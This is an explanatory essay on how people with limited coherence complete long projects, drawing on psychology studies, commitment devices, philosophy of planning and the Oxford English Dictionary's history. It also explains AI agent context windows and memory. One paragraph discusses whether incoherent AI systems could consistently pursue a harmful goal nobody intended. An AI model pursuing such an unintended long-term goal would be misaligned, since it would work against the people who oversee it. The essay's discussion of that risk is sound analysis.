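# How people of limited coherence complete long projects, and whether AI agents could do the same

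## What does it mean for a person or an AI agent to have limited coherence?

Coherence over time is the degree to which an agent's actions keep serving the same goal. People have limited coherence. They forget what they meant to do, put off the dull parts, or lose interest and take up something else. Hardly anyone holds to one plan for thirty years without long lapses. Yet people finish thirty-year projects, and some that take far longer. Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248, abandoned it half-built in the sixteenth century, and completed it in 1880.

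In a blog post, the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described human beings as "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior", with objectives that change over time. He also suggested that the internal rules of organisations may steer many people towards a more coherent goal than they could manage alone. If that is right, a project can be more coherent than anyone working on it. The extra coherence probably comes from habits, commitments, written records, division of labour and organisations.

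### Agents and long-horizon goals

An agent is a person or AI system that takes a series of actions to bring about an outcome, called its goal. A long-horizon goal is one the agent can reach only through many steps that depend on one another, over a long period.

The word "dependent" matters more than the word "long". If someone walks every morning for thirty years, each walk does good by itself, so missing a month loses only that month's benefit. But a house is built in steps that depend on each other. *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong (tsvibt, 2022), gives the example of a construction crew that digs trenches, pours concrete and nails up studs, where most of the intermediate stages are useless as a home. If the crew leaves after the first floor, nearly all of its work so far is wasted.

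A person or an AI agent has limited coherence when, without outside help, it tends to stop pursuing a long-term goal before reaching it. Coherence comes in degrees, and it is compatible with changing one's methods. A novelist who throws away three drafts and moves the story to another century is still writing the novel, but one who works just as hard, starts four books and finishes none shows less coherence. The definition specifies "without outside help" because most of the devices people use to finish things are external to the mind.

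### Other properties that go by the same name

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, coherence means that an agent's choices should not contradict one another. This is better called preference consistency. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay ten cents to swap a drink for one she prefers. Starting with juice, she pays to swap it for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for juice. She now has the drink she started with and thirty cents less, and a trader can repeat the cycle. This is what tsvibt means by a mind that others can pump for resources.

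The same woman may have spent twenty years compiling one dictionary. Her muddle about drinks does it no harm. A man could have the opposite trouble: on any given day his preferences are in perfect order, but every spring he wakes up with a new set, equally orderly, and so he never completes anything that takes two years. (A trader who met him in both years could exploit the change as well. The textbook test looks at one set of preferences at a time.)

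A long project also needs plans that support one another, and plans can be free of conflict without doing so. *Coherence and Incoherence* (Risberg and Fogal, 2025) argues against the common assumption that a set of attitudes is coherent as long as it is not incoherent, because this assumption can't distinguish attitudes that support one another from unrelated ones. For example, someone who intends to learn Finnish, repaint the kitchen and vote on Thursday has three intentions that don't conflict but don't support one another either.

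A different quantity has caused more confusion in discussions of AI. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a research programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had AI models attempt the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, such as a habit of picking one particular wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 (every mistake is the same) to 1 (the mistakes have no pattern).

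This measure is far from the everyday meaning of coherence, because it can rate a model that is always wrong as perfectly coherent and one that is nearly always right as almost entirely incoherent. Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct, and answers are scored by squared error, one of the three scorings that Hägele and colleagues tried. One model answers B in all 100 attempts. Its error is 2, the maximum on this scale, and all of it is bias, so its error incoherence is 0. Another model answers A 97 times, and B, C and D once each. Its error is only 0.06, but 0.0588 of that is variance, so its error incoherence is 0.0588/0.06, or 0.98.

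The researchers designed the measure this way to compare models with very different error rates. But it compares separate attempts at the same task, while coherence over time concerns the steps within one attempt. An AI agent that gave up every long job at the fortieth step, in the same way each time, would have an error incoherence of 0 but very little coherence over time.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical LessWrong post from February 2026, objected that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied in the comments, agreeing that the plain word "coherence" had misled readers and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The co-author added that the team had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The paper's current version uses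 the narrower term "error-incoherence".

Simple behaviour can also look like coherence. In a 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein had a small group of volunteers with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning sort 60 entities by coherence, including animals, famous people, organisations and AI models. He explained coherence to them with three questions: how well a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) accounts for the entity's behaviour, how closely its actions fit a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids working against itself.

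One commenter in the 2026 discussion said that asking about a fixed utility function and a self-consistent set of goals brings to mind something with one specific, well-defined goal, which is why a thermostat counts as more coherent than Google. A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it. It never drifts from its goal, but that goal doesn't require it to do one thing in March so that it can do another in November. The volunteers also seem to have had trouble with the word "coherence". Those who ranked intelligence largely agreed with each other, but those who ranked coherence often did not, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the question differently.

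### How well the parts fit, and how much they add up to

Another commenter in the same discussion suggested separating two ideas. "Relative coherence" is how well an agent coordinates its parts, compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. "Absolute coherence" is the ability to put many things together towards a task. The commenter's example is again Google, which is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, but is far more capable. Similarly, a student who crams a textbook can now solve the problems in it, but she hasn't connected the new theorems to the rest of what she knows and would not notice when one was useful elsewhere.

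The distinction has a forerunner in tsvibt's essay of 2022. Counting-down coherence starts from an ideally efficient agent and subtracts: missed opportunities, wasted resources, work done one day and undone the next. Counting-up coherence starts from a rock and adds, asking what skills a mind has and how they combine to get something done. (So the rock that has a perfect score for error incoherence is at zero on this scale.)

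A rough formula from Sohl-Dickstein connects the two. An entity's effective capability is about equal to its total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the entity applies coherently. With invented numbers, a person who has one unit of capability and applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 0.5. An organisation of 1,000 people with one unit each that wastes 95 per cent of the total still has an effective capability of 50. The organisation is much less coherent than the person by the relative standard, but it gets a hundred times as much done.

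It is less clear whether the two properties can stay far apart. tsvibt thinks they converge, because the more skills and strategies a mind can bring to a task, the harder it is for an onlooker to find errors in what it does. Enough counting-up coherence would then start to look like the counting-down kind. Google is a fairly good counterexample, at least up to its own size, since it has a lot of the first kind without much of the second. Both sides rely on examples and reasoning about them, without measurements.

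The most telling example for long projects is a person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment, although the record shows that this approach doesn't work. Their aims at different times don't fit together, so what they plan in January conflicts with what they want when they have to carry it out in June. Most human limits on coherence over time take this form. This kind of incoherence doesn't settle how much a person can accomplish with the right arrangements or as a member of a larger group.

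### How an AI agent runs

An AI agent's episodes can be separate in a much more literal sense than a person's.

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Training gives the model knowledge by adjusting numbers called parameters, so Anthropic calls this knowledge parametric memory. Ordinary use does not change the parameters, so whatever the model needs to know about the current job has to be in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory. Everything counts towards the limit, including the instructions, all earlier messages, the contents of any file the model has opened, and the model's own output.

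The limit is high by human standards. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with about 500 pages of text. Most of Anthropic's recent models can take a million tokens, which would be about 2,500 pages. But an agent that reads source code and test logs all day gets through pages quickly, and a model's recall of what it has read gets worse as the window fills, well before it is full.

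A model alone only writes text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The harness, which is the software around the model, runs that loop. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug, the harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, perhaps one that opens files and one that runs tests. The model writes a request to open a certain file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the text so far, and sends the whole text back to the model. The model then writes a correction, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and adds the results. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the harness stops the loop. The model retains nothing between calls, so all the continuity is in the growing text.

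When that text approaches the limit, the harness has to shorten it. It can have the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Or it can clear the window and start a fresh agent with handover notes on the state of the work and the next steps. Both methods lose information, and Anthropic's engineers warn that a summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later.

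An AI agent starts each session, or run, with no memory of earlier ones except what was stored outside the model. Anthropic's *Agents that remember* (2026), which announced a workshop in London that May on fixing this, begins: "Every time you close a session, your agent loses everything it learned." Developers can now partly overcome this loss. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a feature named "dreaming", which consolidates past transcripts into something later sessions can use. With it, the agents that the company Harvey uses for legal work remember workarounds for awkward file types from one session to the next.

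Nor does a session have to end when the window fills. An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for writing whole applications had the model Claude Opus 4.5 work through a build in one continuous session, with compaction along the way, where an earlier model had needed repeated fresh starts. (Engineers also use the word for something else. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a "session" is the saved log of everything that happened during a run, which sits outside the context window.)

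An AI agent can lose track of a project for a reason that has no close human equivalent. If its notes are poor, it starts a new session with no memory of the project, whereas a person who drops a project usually still remembers it.

Some researchers, including Sohl-Dickstein and Hägele et al., conclude that because present AI systems are incoherent, they are unlikely to consistently pursue a harmful goal that nobody intended them to have. On this view, an agent that can't stay on a long task can't stay on a dangerous long-term plan either. Human experience seems to count against this view, because people who can't reliably stick to a plan for a year have finished projects that took decades.

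## Why do people drift from their plans, and what do habits and commitments change?

People who fall short of a plan often blame themselves for not wanting it enough. Psychologists have tested that explanation by increasing how much people want to do something and then checking whether they do it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 such experiments. Each randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a comparison group, and later compared the two groups' behavior.

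Webb and Sheeran expressed the changes in intention and behaviour as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far people typically are from the average). By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 but changed behaviour by only 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher on intention than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, but higher on behaviour than only about 64 per cent.

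Some of that 0.36 probably had little to do with intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes 15 further experiments from the same review in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. A treatment can also work in other ways, such as by making people more confident in their ability to act. Two later reviews were narrower. One covered 11 experiments on exercise, in which intention rose by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15. The other covered 25 experiments on exercise and diet, in which the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

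So behaviour improved between a third and two thirds as much as intention did. Wanting something more does help, and the experiments that changed intentions most also tended to change behaviour most, but much of the added intention did not turn into action. Sheeran and Webb (2016) add in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that statistical simulations lead to the same conclusion.

### Putting things off

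One way to lose ground between deciding and doing is to procrastinate, which means to delay something you intended to do although you expect to be worse off for the delay. Steel (2007), in *The Nature of Procrastination*, combined 691 correlations from 216 works on the subject. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that two things are unrelated.)

Procrastinators plan to do about as much work as anyone else. The average correlation between procrastination and the amount of work people planned was −0.03. Procrastinators differ in how much of that work they do. The gap between their planned and actual work is wider when they plan two weeks ahead than one week ahead. It narrows as the deadline approaches, and just before the deadline they do more than they had planned.

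Steel also compared the supposed causes:

| Trait or circumstance | Average correlation with procrastination | Number of correlations combined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | −0.58 | 21 |
| Distractibility | 0.45 | 13 |
| Impulsiveness | 0.41 | 22 |
| Unpleasantness of the task | 0.40 | 8 |
| Confidence in one's ability (self-efficacy) | −0.38 | 39 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 59 |
| Perfectionism | −0.03 | 24 |
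| Intelligence or aptitude | 0.03 | 14 |

Impulsive people tend to procrastinate when work is dull or unpleasant. Perfectionism and intelligence have almost nothing to do with procrastination, though people often blame perfectionism. Neuroticism is weakly linked to it, which Steel attributes mostly to the impulsiveness that some questionnaires count as part of neuroticism.

The top row of the table needs some caution because most of the studies asked students to rate themselves, and self-control questionnaires often include items about wasting time before starting work. The self-control and procrastination scales therefore partly measure the same thing. The weaker correlations further down are harder to explain this way. The tendency to procrastinate also seems to last. When 281 people filled in the same procrastination questionnaire twice, ten years apart, their scores correlated at 0.77.

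Older people report procrastinating less than younger ones. Steel cites the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, who suggested that many people who procrastinate only moderately have no special self-control but have worked out schemes for limiting their procrastination.

### Expecting to finish sooner

A plan can also be wrong from the start. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the confident belief that your own project will go as planned, even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994).

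In the first study, an interviewer telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were in the last semester of an honours thesis, and asked when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the real dates. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 11 of the 37 finished by the date they had named. The 55.5-day average understates the delay because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

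The interviewer had also asked the students when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their answers averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished in that time. Still, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

A thesis is an unusual task, so the second study had about 100 students pick ordinary jobs they meant to finish within a week. Academic work took 10.7 days when they had predicted 5.8, and jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning a flat took 9.2 when they had predicted 5.0. On average, the students had been 74 per cent sure of their academic predictions, but they met 37 per cent of them. Telling some students in advance that the researchers would check made no difference to their optimism, so they were probably not just trying to look good.

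In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7 per cent were about past experience, and 3 per cent were about what might go wrong. When the researchers in the fourth study told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction, the students no longer tended to underestimate how long the work would take. In the fifth study, people predicting for somebody else made more use of that person's record and expected the work to take longer than it did.

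*Backward planning*, a later paper that tested whether it helps to plan from the end to the start, reports that researchers have found the same underestimation in personal, academic and work tasks. But *Self-regulation of time* (2022) notes that the literature is divided over whether people generally guess too low or too high. It also separates two questions: how many hours a task needs, and on what date it will be done. A student can be right that an essay takes ten hours and still be wrong that it will be ready on Thursday. Buehler and his co-authors asked about the date, which distractions and other duties can delay.

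Optimism about finishing on time also contributes to procrastination. Steel describes an experiment in which extremely optimistic participants were the most likely to put off starting an unpleasant task, because they thought they could delay and still finish in time.

### Preference reversal

Someone who has set aside Saturday for the thesis, and has the whole day free, may still go out with friends. A change in what the person wants would explain this, but a bad forecast would not. In a preference reversal, someone prefers the larger, later reward while both rewards are far off, then switches to the smaller, sooner one when it comes close, even though only the time until each reward has changed.

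A simple formula produces this pattern:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is how much a reward is worth to the person now, A is its size, D is the delay until it arrives, and k is how strongly delay reduces that worth. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have either 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
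| 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| 10 | 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

For the first eight days this person sincerely means to wait for the 100. On day 8 the two look equally good, and after that the 50 looks better. If asked again on day 10, the person will choose the 50, and anyone who relied on the earlier promise will feel let down.

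The preference reverses because of the shape of the curve. Economists traditionally assume that a reward loses a fixed percentage of its value for each day of delay. Since the 100 always arrives three days after the 50, the ratio between their values would then stay the same as they get closer, and whichever reward is ahead on day 0 would still be ahead on day 10. With the hyperbolic formula, three extra days hardly matter when the wait is already ten days long, but they matter a great deal when the 50 is available right now.

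Most people discount money much less steeply than a k of 1 per day implies. With these amounts, anyone whose k is below one third would wait for the 100. More patient people can still reverse their preference, but only when the two rewards are closer in value.

Steel explains procrastination with a similar formula that also includes how likely the person thinks success is. His example is a student who gets an essay on 15 September that is due on 15 December. Socialising is always available at once, so its pull stays constant. The reward for a good essay is three months away, so its pull grows only as the date approaches. It overtakes the pull of socialising on 3 December, leaving the student 12 days to write. He intended to write the essay all along, and the theory predicts that he would have said so in October.

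Steel cites experiments in which pigeons similarly put off a small amount of work and accepted much more work later for the same reward. Hyperbolic discounting is only one explanation. A person may reasonably prefer the sooner reward because the later one might never arrive, and a change of mood or new information can also reverse a choice. But the formula suggests intervening some days before the tempting moment, when the person still prefers the larger reward.

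### Plans that name the moment

The easiest remedy is to add one sentence to the plan, called an implementation intention. It has the form "when situation X arises, I will do Y", for example "when I have cleared the breakfast table on Saturday, I will open chapter three." A goal intention gives only the aim, such as "I intend to finish the thesis."

A person can deliberately choose a situation in advance and link it to an action, so that the situation later brings the action to mind with little further thought. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, call this mechanism strategic automaticity. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2025), in *Psychology of Planning*, discuss benefits for attention and for prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the time comes. The technique is therefore useful against forgetting as well as reluctance.

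In 2006 the same two psychologists reviewed 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found an average effect of d = 0.65 on goal achievement. A change of about that size in intentions had improved behaviour by only 0.36. Since then the average has shrunk. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2025), in *The when and how of planning*, analysed 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people badly wanted the goal.

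The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation intentions*, a summary of that analysis, reports an average effect of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, which raises such averages. One statistical correction for this bias lowered the overall figure only to 0.35, but another lowered it to 0.15, so the true effect is probably positive but rather small. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a review of 42 studies with nearly 13,000 participants, found a small-to-medium benefit.

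In a field experiment published in 2011 by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 3,272 employees received a mailing about free flu vaccination at work. About 33 per cent of the comparison group got vaccinated. Adding a line that prompted employees to write down a date and time raised this by 4.2 percentage points, a good result for such a small change. A prompt to write down only the date raised it by 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

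But getting vaccinated takes only ten minutes. In a 2018 paper, *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Mariana Carrera and colleagues tested the method on gym visits, which people have to repeat. They asked members of a private gym to choose the days and times of their visits over the next two weeks, while a comparison group recorded past exercise instead. Among the 877 participants, the planners did not go to the gym any more often than the others, though most of them believed that planning helped. So if-then plans seem to help people act once, but there is less reason to expect them to keep someone working on a thesis for forty Saturdays.

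### Habits

People can try to turn recurring actions into habits, which are behaviours that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. With an implementation intention, a person tries to link a situation to an action with a single decision. A habit builds that link through repetition, which takes longer, but the person then no longer has to remember the plan.

Phillippa Lally and colleagues measured how long habits take to form in *How are habits formed*, a 2010 study. They asked 96 volunteers to eat, drink or do something of their choice in the same setting every day for 12 weeks, such as drinking a glass of water after breakfast. Each day the volunteers rated how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose quickly at first and then levelled off. For the people whose ratings followed this curve well, the median time to get close to the plateau was 66 days, with a range from 18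 to 254. Times beyond 84 days are projections, because the study ended then. Missing a single day made no real difference.

The famous figure of 66 days rests on thin evidence. The curve fitted well for only 39 of the 96 volunteers, and the study measured habit by asking people how the behaviour felt. It had no comparison group, so it can describe how a habit grows but not how much more people achieve because of it. A larger 2023 study by Anastasia Buyalskaya and colleagues used records of gym visits and of handwashing by hospital staff. Handwashing habits took weeks to form and gym habits took months, so there is probably no standard time for forming a habit.

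Habits solve part of the problem of preference reversal, because someone who sits down to write at seven every morning isn't weighing the thesis against other ways to spend the morning. But they help more with a daily walk than with building a house. In a long project the steps depend on each other and differ from day to day, so a writer whose habit gets them to the desk still has to decide what chapter three should contain. The finding about missed days is encouraging for people of limited coherence, because it means someone can lapse now and then and still keep the habit.

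### Deadlines

Deadlines have a strong effect on when people finish. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, 62 students had academic work with a deadline set by someone else. On average, the work was due in 12.9 days, and the students predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81 per cent met the deadline, and 39 per cent met their own prediction. The deadline correlated strongly with when they finished (0.82) but only weakly with when they predicted they would finish (0.23), which suggests that they were working to the deadline without knowing it.

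A deadline shortens D in the formula. An intermediate deadline shortens it for part of the project, which gives people a reason to work in October as well as in December. People can also set such deadlines for themselves.

Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested this in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). Two classes of executives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 99 people in total, had to write three papers during a course. In one class the teacher set evenly spaced deadlines. In the other, students chose their own deadlines, which were then binding, with a penalty of 1 per cent of the grade for each day of delay. A student who expected no trouble with self-control would have put all three on the last day, since an earlier deadline only added the risk of a penalty. Most chose earlier dates anyway, which suggests they knew they might procrastinate. But they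 did not space the dates as well as the teacher had, and their grades were lower, averaging about 86 against 89.

In a second experiment, 60 people had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, those who set their own came next, and those with a single deadline at the end did worst. Both experiments were small, and the first compared two whole classes, which may have differed in other ways.

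Later work is less encouraging about self-imposed deadlines. In 2020, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman published a field experiment with students who had to complete a set of tasks. Demand for self-imposed deadlines was strong, as Ariely and Wertenbroch had found, but the deadlines did not increase the share of tasks the students completed. People know they need a push but are not very good at designing one. A deadline is probably safer when someone else is waiting for the work.

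### Commitment contracts

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents abandoning a plan later. In the worked example, the person with k = 1 could sign a contract on day 5 to pay a forfeit for taking the 50. On day 10 the person values the 50 at 50 and the 100 at 25, so a forfeit of more than 25, payable on the spot, makes waiting the better choice. If the forfeit fell due only on day 13, it would have to exceed 100, because the person discounts penalties too, so a commitment device works best when its penalty falls at the moment of temptation.

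In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin describe testing a savings account based on this principle in the Philippines. They randomly chose about half of 1,777 current or former customers of a rural bank and offered them the account. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, but customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings target they had chosen. Although this is on paper strictly worse than an ordinary account, 28 per cent of those offered it accepted. Women whose earlier answers had shown a preference reversal were especially likely to accept.

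After a year, the average balance among everyone the researchers chose for the offer, including those who turned it down, had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the comparison group. This is a large effect on saving at that bank, though the trial covered only one year.

Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman applied the idea to smoking, also in the Philippines, in their 2010 paper *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers could pay money into an account for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got the money back, and if they failed, it went to charity. Only 11 per cent of smokers offered the account signed up. Those offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the comparison group, and a surprise test at 12 months showed that the effect had lasted.

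If the offer did nothing for the smokers who refused it, the whole three-point gain came from the 11 per cent who signed, and the contract raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). So the contract seems to help those who sign it a lot, but nearly nine in ten smokers turned it down.

An American trial shows the same trade-off more directly. In 2015 Scott Halpern and colleagues reported on 2,538 people assigned at random to different programmes for giving up smoking. About 90 per cent accepted a programme that paid them for quitting, but only 14 per cent accepted one that required a deposit of their own money. At six months, 16 per cent of everyone assigned to the reward programmes had stopped smoking, against 10 per cent of those assigned to the deposit programmes. But among people who would have accepted either, the researchers estimated that the quit rate was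 13 percentage points higher with the deposit.

Overconfidence probably explains some of the low take-up. Someone who is 74 per cent sure of finishing on time sees little reason to accept a penalty for finishing late. The people who most need a commitment device may be the least likely to expect to need it. Others have good reasons to refuse, since a contract also penalizes someone who loses a job and needs the savings, and some smokers don't want to quit.

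### Deciding once

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans because they lack the time and attention to work out the best thing to do at every moment. In his view, an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who intends to do something normally stops asking whether to do it and starts asking how.

This makes plans stable, meaning that people don't reopen them without a good reason, and partial, meaning that people leave the details for later. Suppose a woman decides in March to walk across Portugal in September. She hasn't chosen a route or bought boots, but the decision already shapes what she does. She now needs to find a route, and she can rule out options such as a job that starts in September. She also no longer has to compare the walk with every other possible use of the month.

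Stability also protects against preference reversal. If the person in the worked example decides on day 0 to wait for the 100 and doesn't reconsider on day 10, she gets the 100 instead of the 50 she would have taken had she reconsidered.

Sticking to a plan looks odd from the point of view of rational choice if the person would change her mind on reflection, because she seems to be obeying a past decision that she no longer agrees with. Bratman judges the general habit of not reconsidering by how well it serves the person over time, and he counts a particular refusal to reconsider as reasonable if it comes from a good habit of this kind. The habit has to allow for important new information. A doctoral student should reconsider her project if she learns that someone else has already published her result, but not just because the work bores her one afternoon. It is hard to tell such cases apart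 in the moment, and the theory gives no formula for doing so.

Some evidence fits Bratman's emphasis on stability. Conner and Norman report that, of the many factors that might affect whether people carry out an intention to exercise, the intention's stability over time had the most consistent effect, which appeared in 10 of 13 tests. In another study they cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with relatively stable intentions and 0.27 for people with less stable ones. These studies observed people without making anyone's intentions more stable, so some people may have kept an intention because they were finding it easy to carry out.

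His theory also shows that the remedies reduce the number of times a person must choose well. A saver with a locked account decides once, instead of every time she passes the bank. The if-then plan moves a decision from Saturday morning to the evening when the person wrote the plan, and the habit gradually removes the decision. An intermediate deadline fits less neatly, since it adds a date, but it reduces the number of days on which putting the work off seems harmless.

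Suppose someone makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time, and a single wrong choice ends the project. The chance of getting through 100 such choices is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. With ten choices it's about 60 per cent. Real projects are more forgiving, as the volunteers who missed a day of their new habit found, but a person can still greatly improve the odds by having fewer choices to make, without becoming more reliable at each one.

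No trial described here lasted much longer than a year, and most of the effects were modest, so these devices alone can't explain how people finish thirty-year projects. The devices also depended partly on other people and institutions. The bank locked up the savings, the teacher spaced the deadlines better than the students did, and a laboratory tested the smokers' urine.

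## How do written records carry a project past forgetting and changes of staff?

Written records help people who have lost their place in a project, which a locked savings account can't do because it only guards against the temptation to give up. A student who returns to her thesis after four months may want to finish it as much as ever and still not remember why she dropped the second dataset, or which chapter her supervisor has approved. A newcomer who takes over a project never knew such things, so both of them depend on earlier notes.

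### What a stranger needs to know

Suppose a man restoring a wooden boat falls ill, and a neighbour who is handy with tools takes over. The neighbour needs to know the goal, because a boat for racing and a boat for taking children fishing need different choices at almost every step. He needs to know the state of the work, such as which planks are new and which have only been painted. He needs to know what the owner tried without success, so that he doesn't buy the glue that failed below the waterline last year. He also needs to know the next step, because the keel bolts may have to go in before the floor.

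People probably leave out the failures most often, and failures are also the hardest to recover later. The neighbour can work out much of the present state by inspecting the planks, but can't see that the owner tried a glue and scraped it off. The same four items belong in the notes that AI agents keep between sessions.

### Memory outside the head

Some philosophers think notes can be more than an aid to memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare two people on their way to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled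 it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

Clark and Chalmers don't count every piece of writing as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, can get at it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking. He also accepted each entry as true when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

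The philosopher Brie Gertler calls this the more contentious part of their argument. The main objection comes from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who say the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A pencil and paper help a mathematician multiply large numbers, but nobody concludes that the pencil is thinking. They add that the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them, while thoughts have meaning without such agreement. Clark replies that his argument rests on the notebook playing the same part in Otto's behaviour that memory plays in Inga's, not on the connection alone.

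For long projects, it hardly matters whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, since both sides agree that it gets him to the museum. But the same conditions apply to project records, which can stand in for memory if people consult them, can find them and trust them. Trust is harder in a handover, when one worker passes unfinished work and notes to the next, because the newcomer did not write the entries and needs some other reason to believe them.

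### The first edition of the Oxford English Dictionary

In 1857 the Philological Society, a group of language scholars in London, decided that English needed a new dictionary. It would give the history of every word, with dated quotations to show when and in what sense people had used it. Richard Trench, a clergyman whose lectures persuaded the Society, said that no single person could collect the material, however long he lived. So the Society asked volunteers to read books and copy out quotations.

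Readers copied each quotation onto its own slip of paper, about six inches by four. They wrote the word at the top left, then the date, author and source, then the quotation. Because the slip gave the source, an editor who had never met the reader could check the quotation against the book. According to the Murray Scriptorium's *Glossary*, volunteer sub-editors sorted the slips alphabetically, then by date and by meaning. An editor worked out the senses of the word from the sorted bundle and wrote the definition, pronunciation and origin on a further "top-slip". The printers set the page from the top-slips and the chosen quotations.

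The system had one great advantage for people who might stop at any time. A reader could copy out ten quotations, lose interest and never write again, and the ten slips would still be useful. (How small contributions add up to a whole is a subject in its own right.)

The first editor, Herbert Coleridge, badly underestimated the job. He had a carpenter build 54 pigeon-holes to hold at most 100,000 slips, according to Simon Winchester's history of the dictionary, excerpted in Tom Clark's *order out of chaos* (2014). In an 1860 letter, Coleridge said he expected to publish the first instalment in about two years, and complained about contributors who promised everything and then put it off. He died of tuberculosis a year later.

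His successor, Frederick Furnivall, was energetic but took on too many projects. He handed whole letters of the alphabet to sub-editors and then lost track of them. In 1868 a magazine reported a general belief that nobody would finish the dictionary. By 1872 work had nearly stopped.

In 1879 Oxford University Press took over the cost of the Oxford English Dictionary, and James Murray, a schoolteacher, became editor. He received about a ton and three-quarters of material. The *Early progress* page of Examining the OED, a website about the dictionary's history, quotes his granddaughter's account of the unpacking. One sack contained a dead rat and another a live mouse with her family. Damp had rotted some slips, and a hamper of slips for words beginning with I had spent years in an empty vicarage. Fewer than half a dozen of the sub-editors had finished their letters of the alphabet and left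 them in order.

Other bundles were missing. The novelist Charlotte Yonge, who had been responsible for N, told Furnivall that she had returned hers years before. "You must have my Ns somewhere", she wrote, in a letter that the University of Newcastle has published online. According to Mental Floss, H turned up in Italy and G narrowly escaped burning. Murray built an iron shed with 1,029 pigeon-holes. In 1880, after about a year of almost continuous sorting, two assistants had reached T.

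Even the slips that survived intact covered ordinary words poorly. To save effort, the Society had given its first readers lists of words it already had and told them to look for others. Examining the OED's *Issues and problems (OED1)* reports that Murray found about 50 slips for "abusion", an obsolete word, and fewer than five for "abuse". He dropped the lists, told readers to collect common words as well, and appealed to the public again. More than 800 new readers sent in a million slips within three years, and the collection eventually passed five million.

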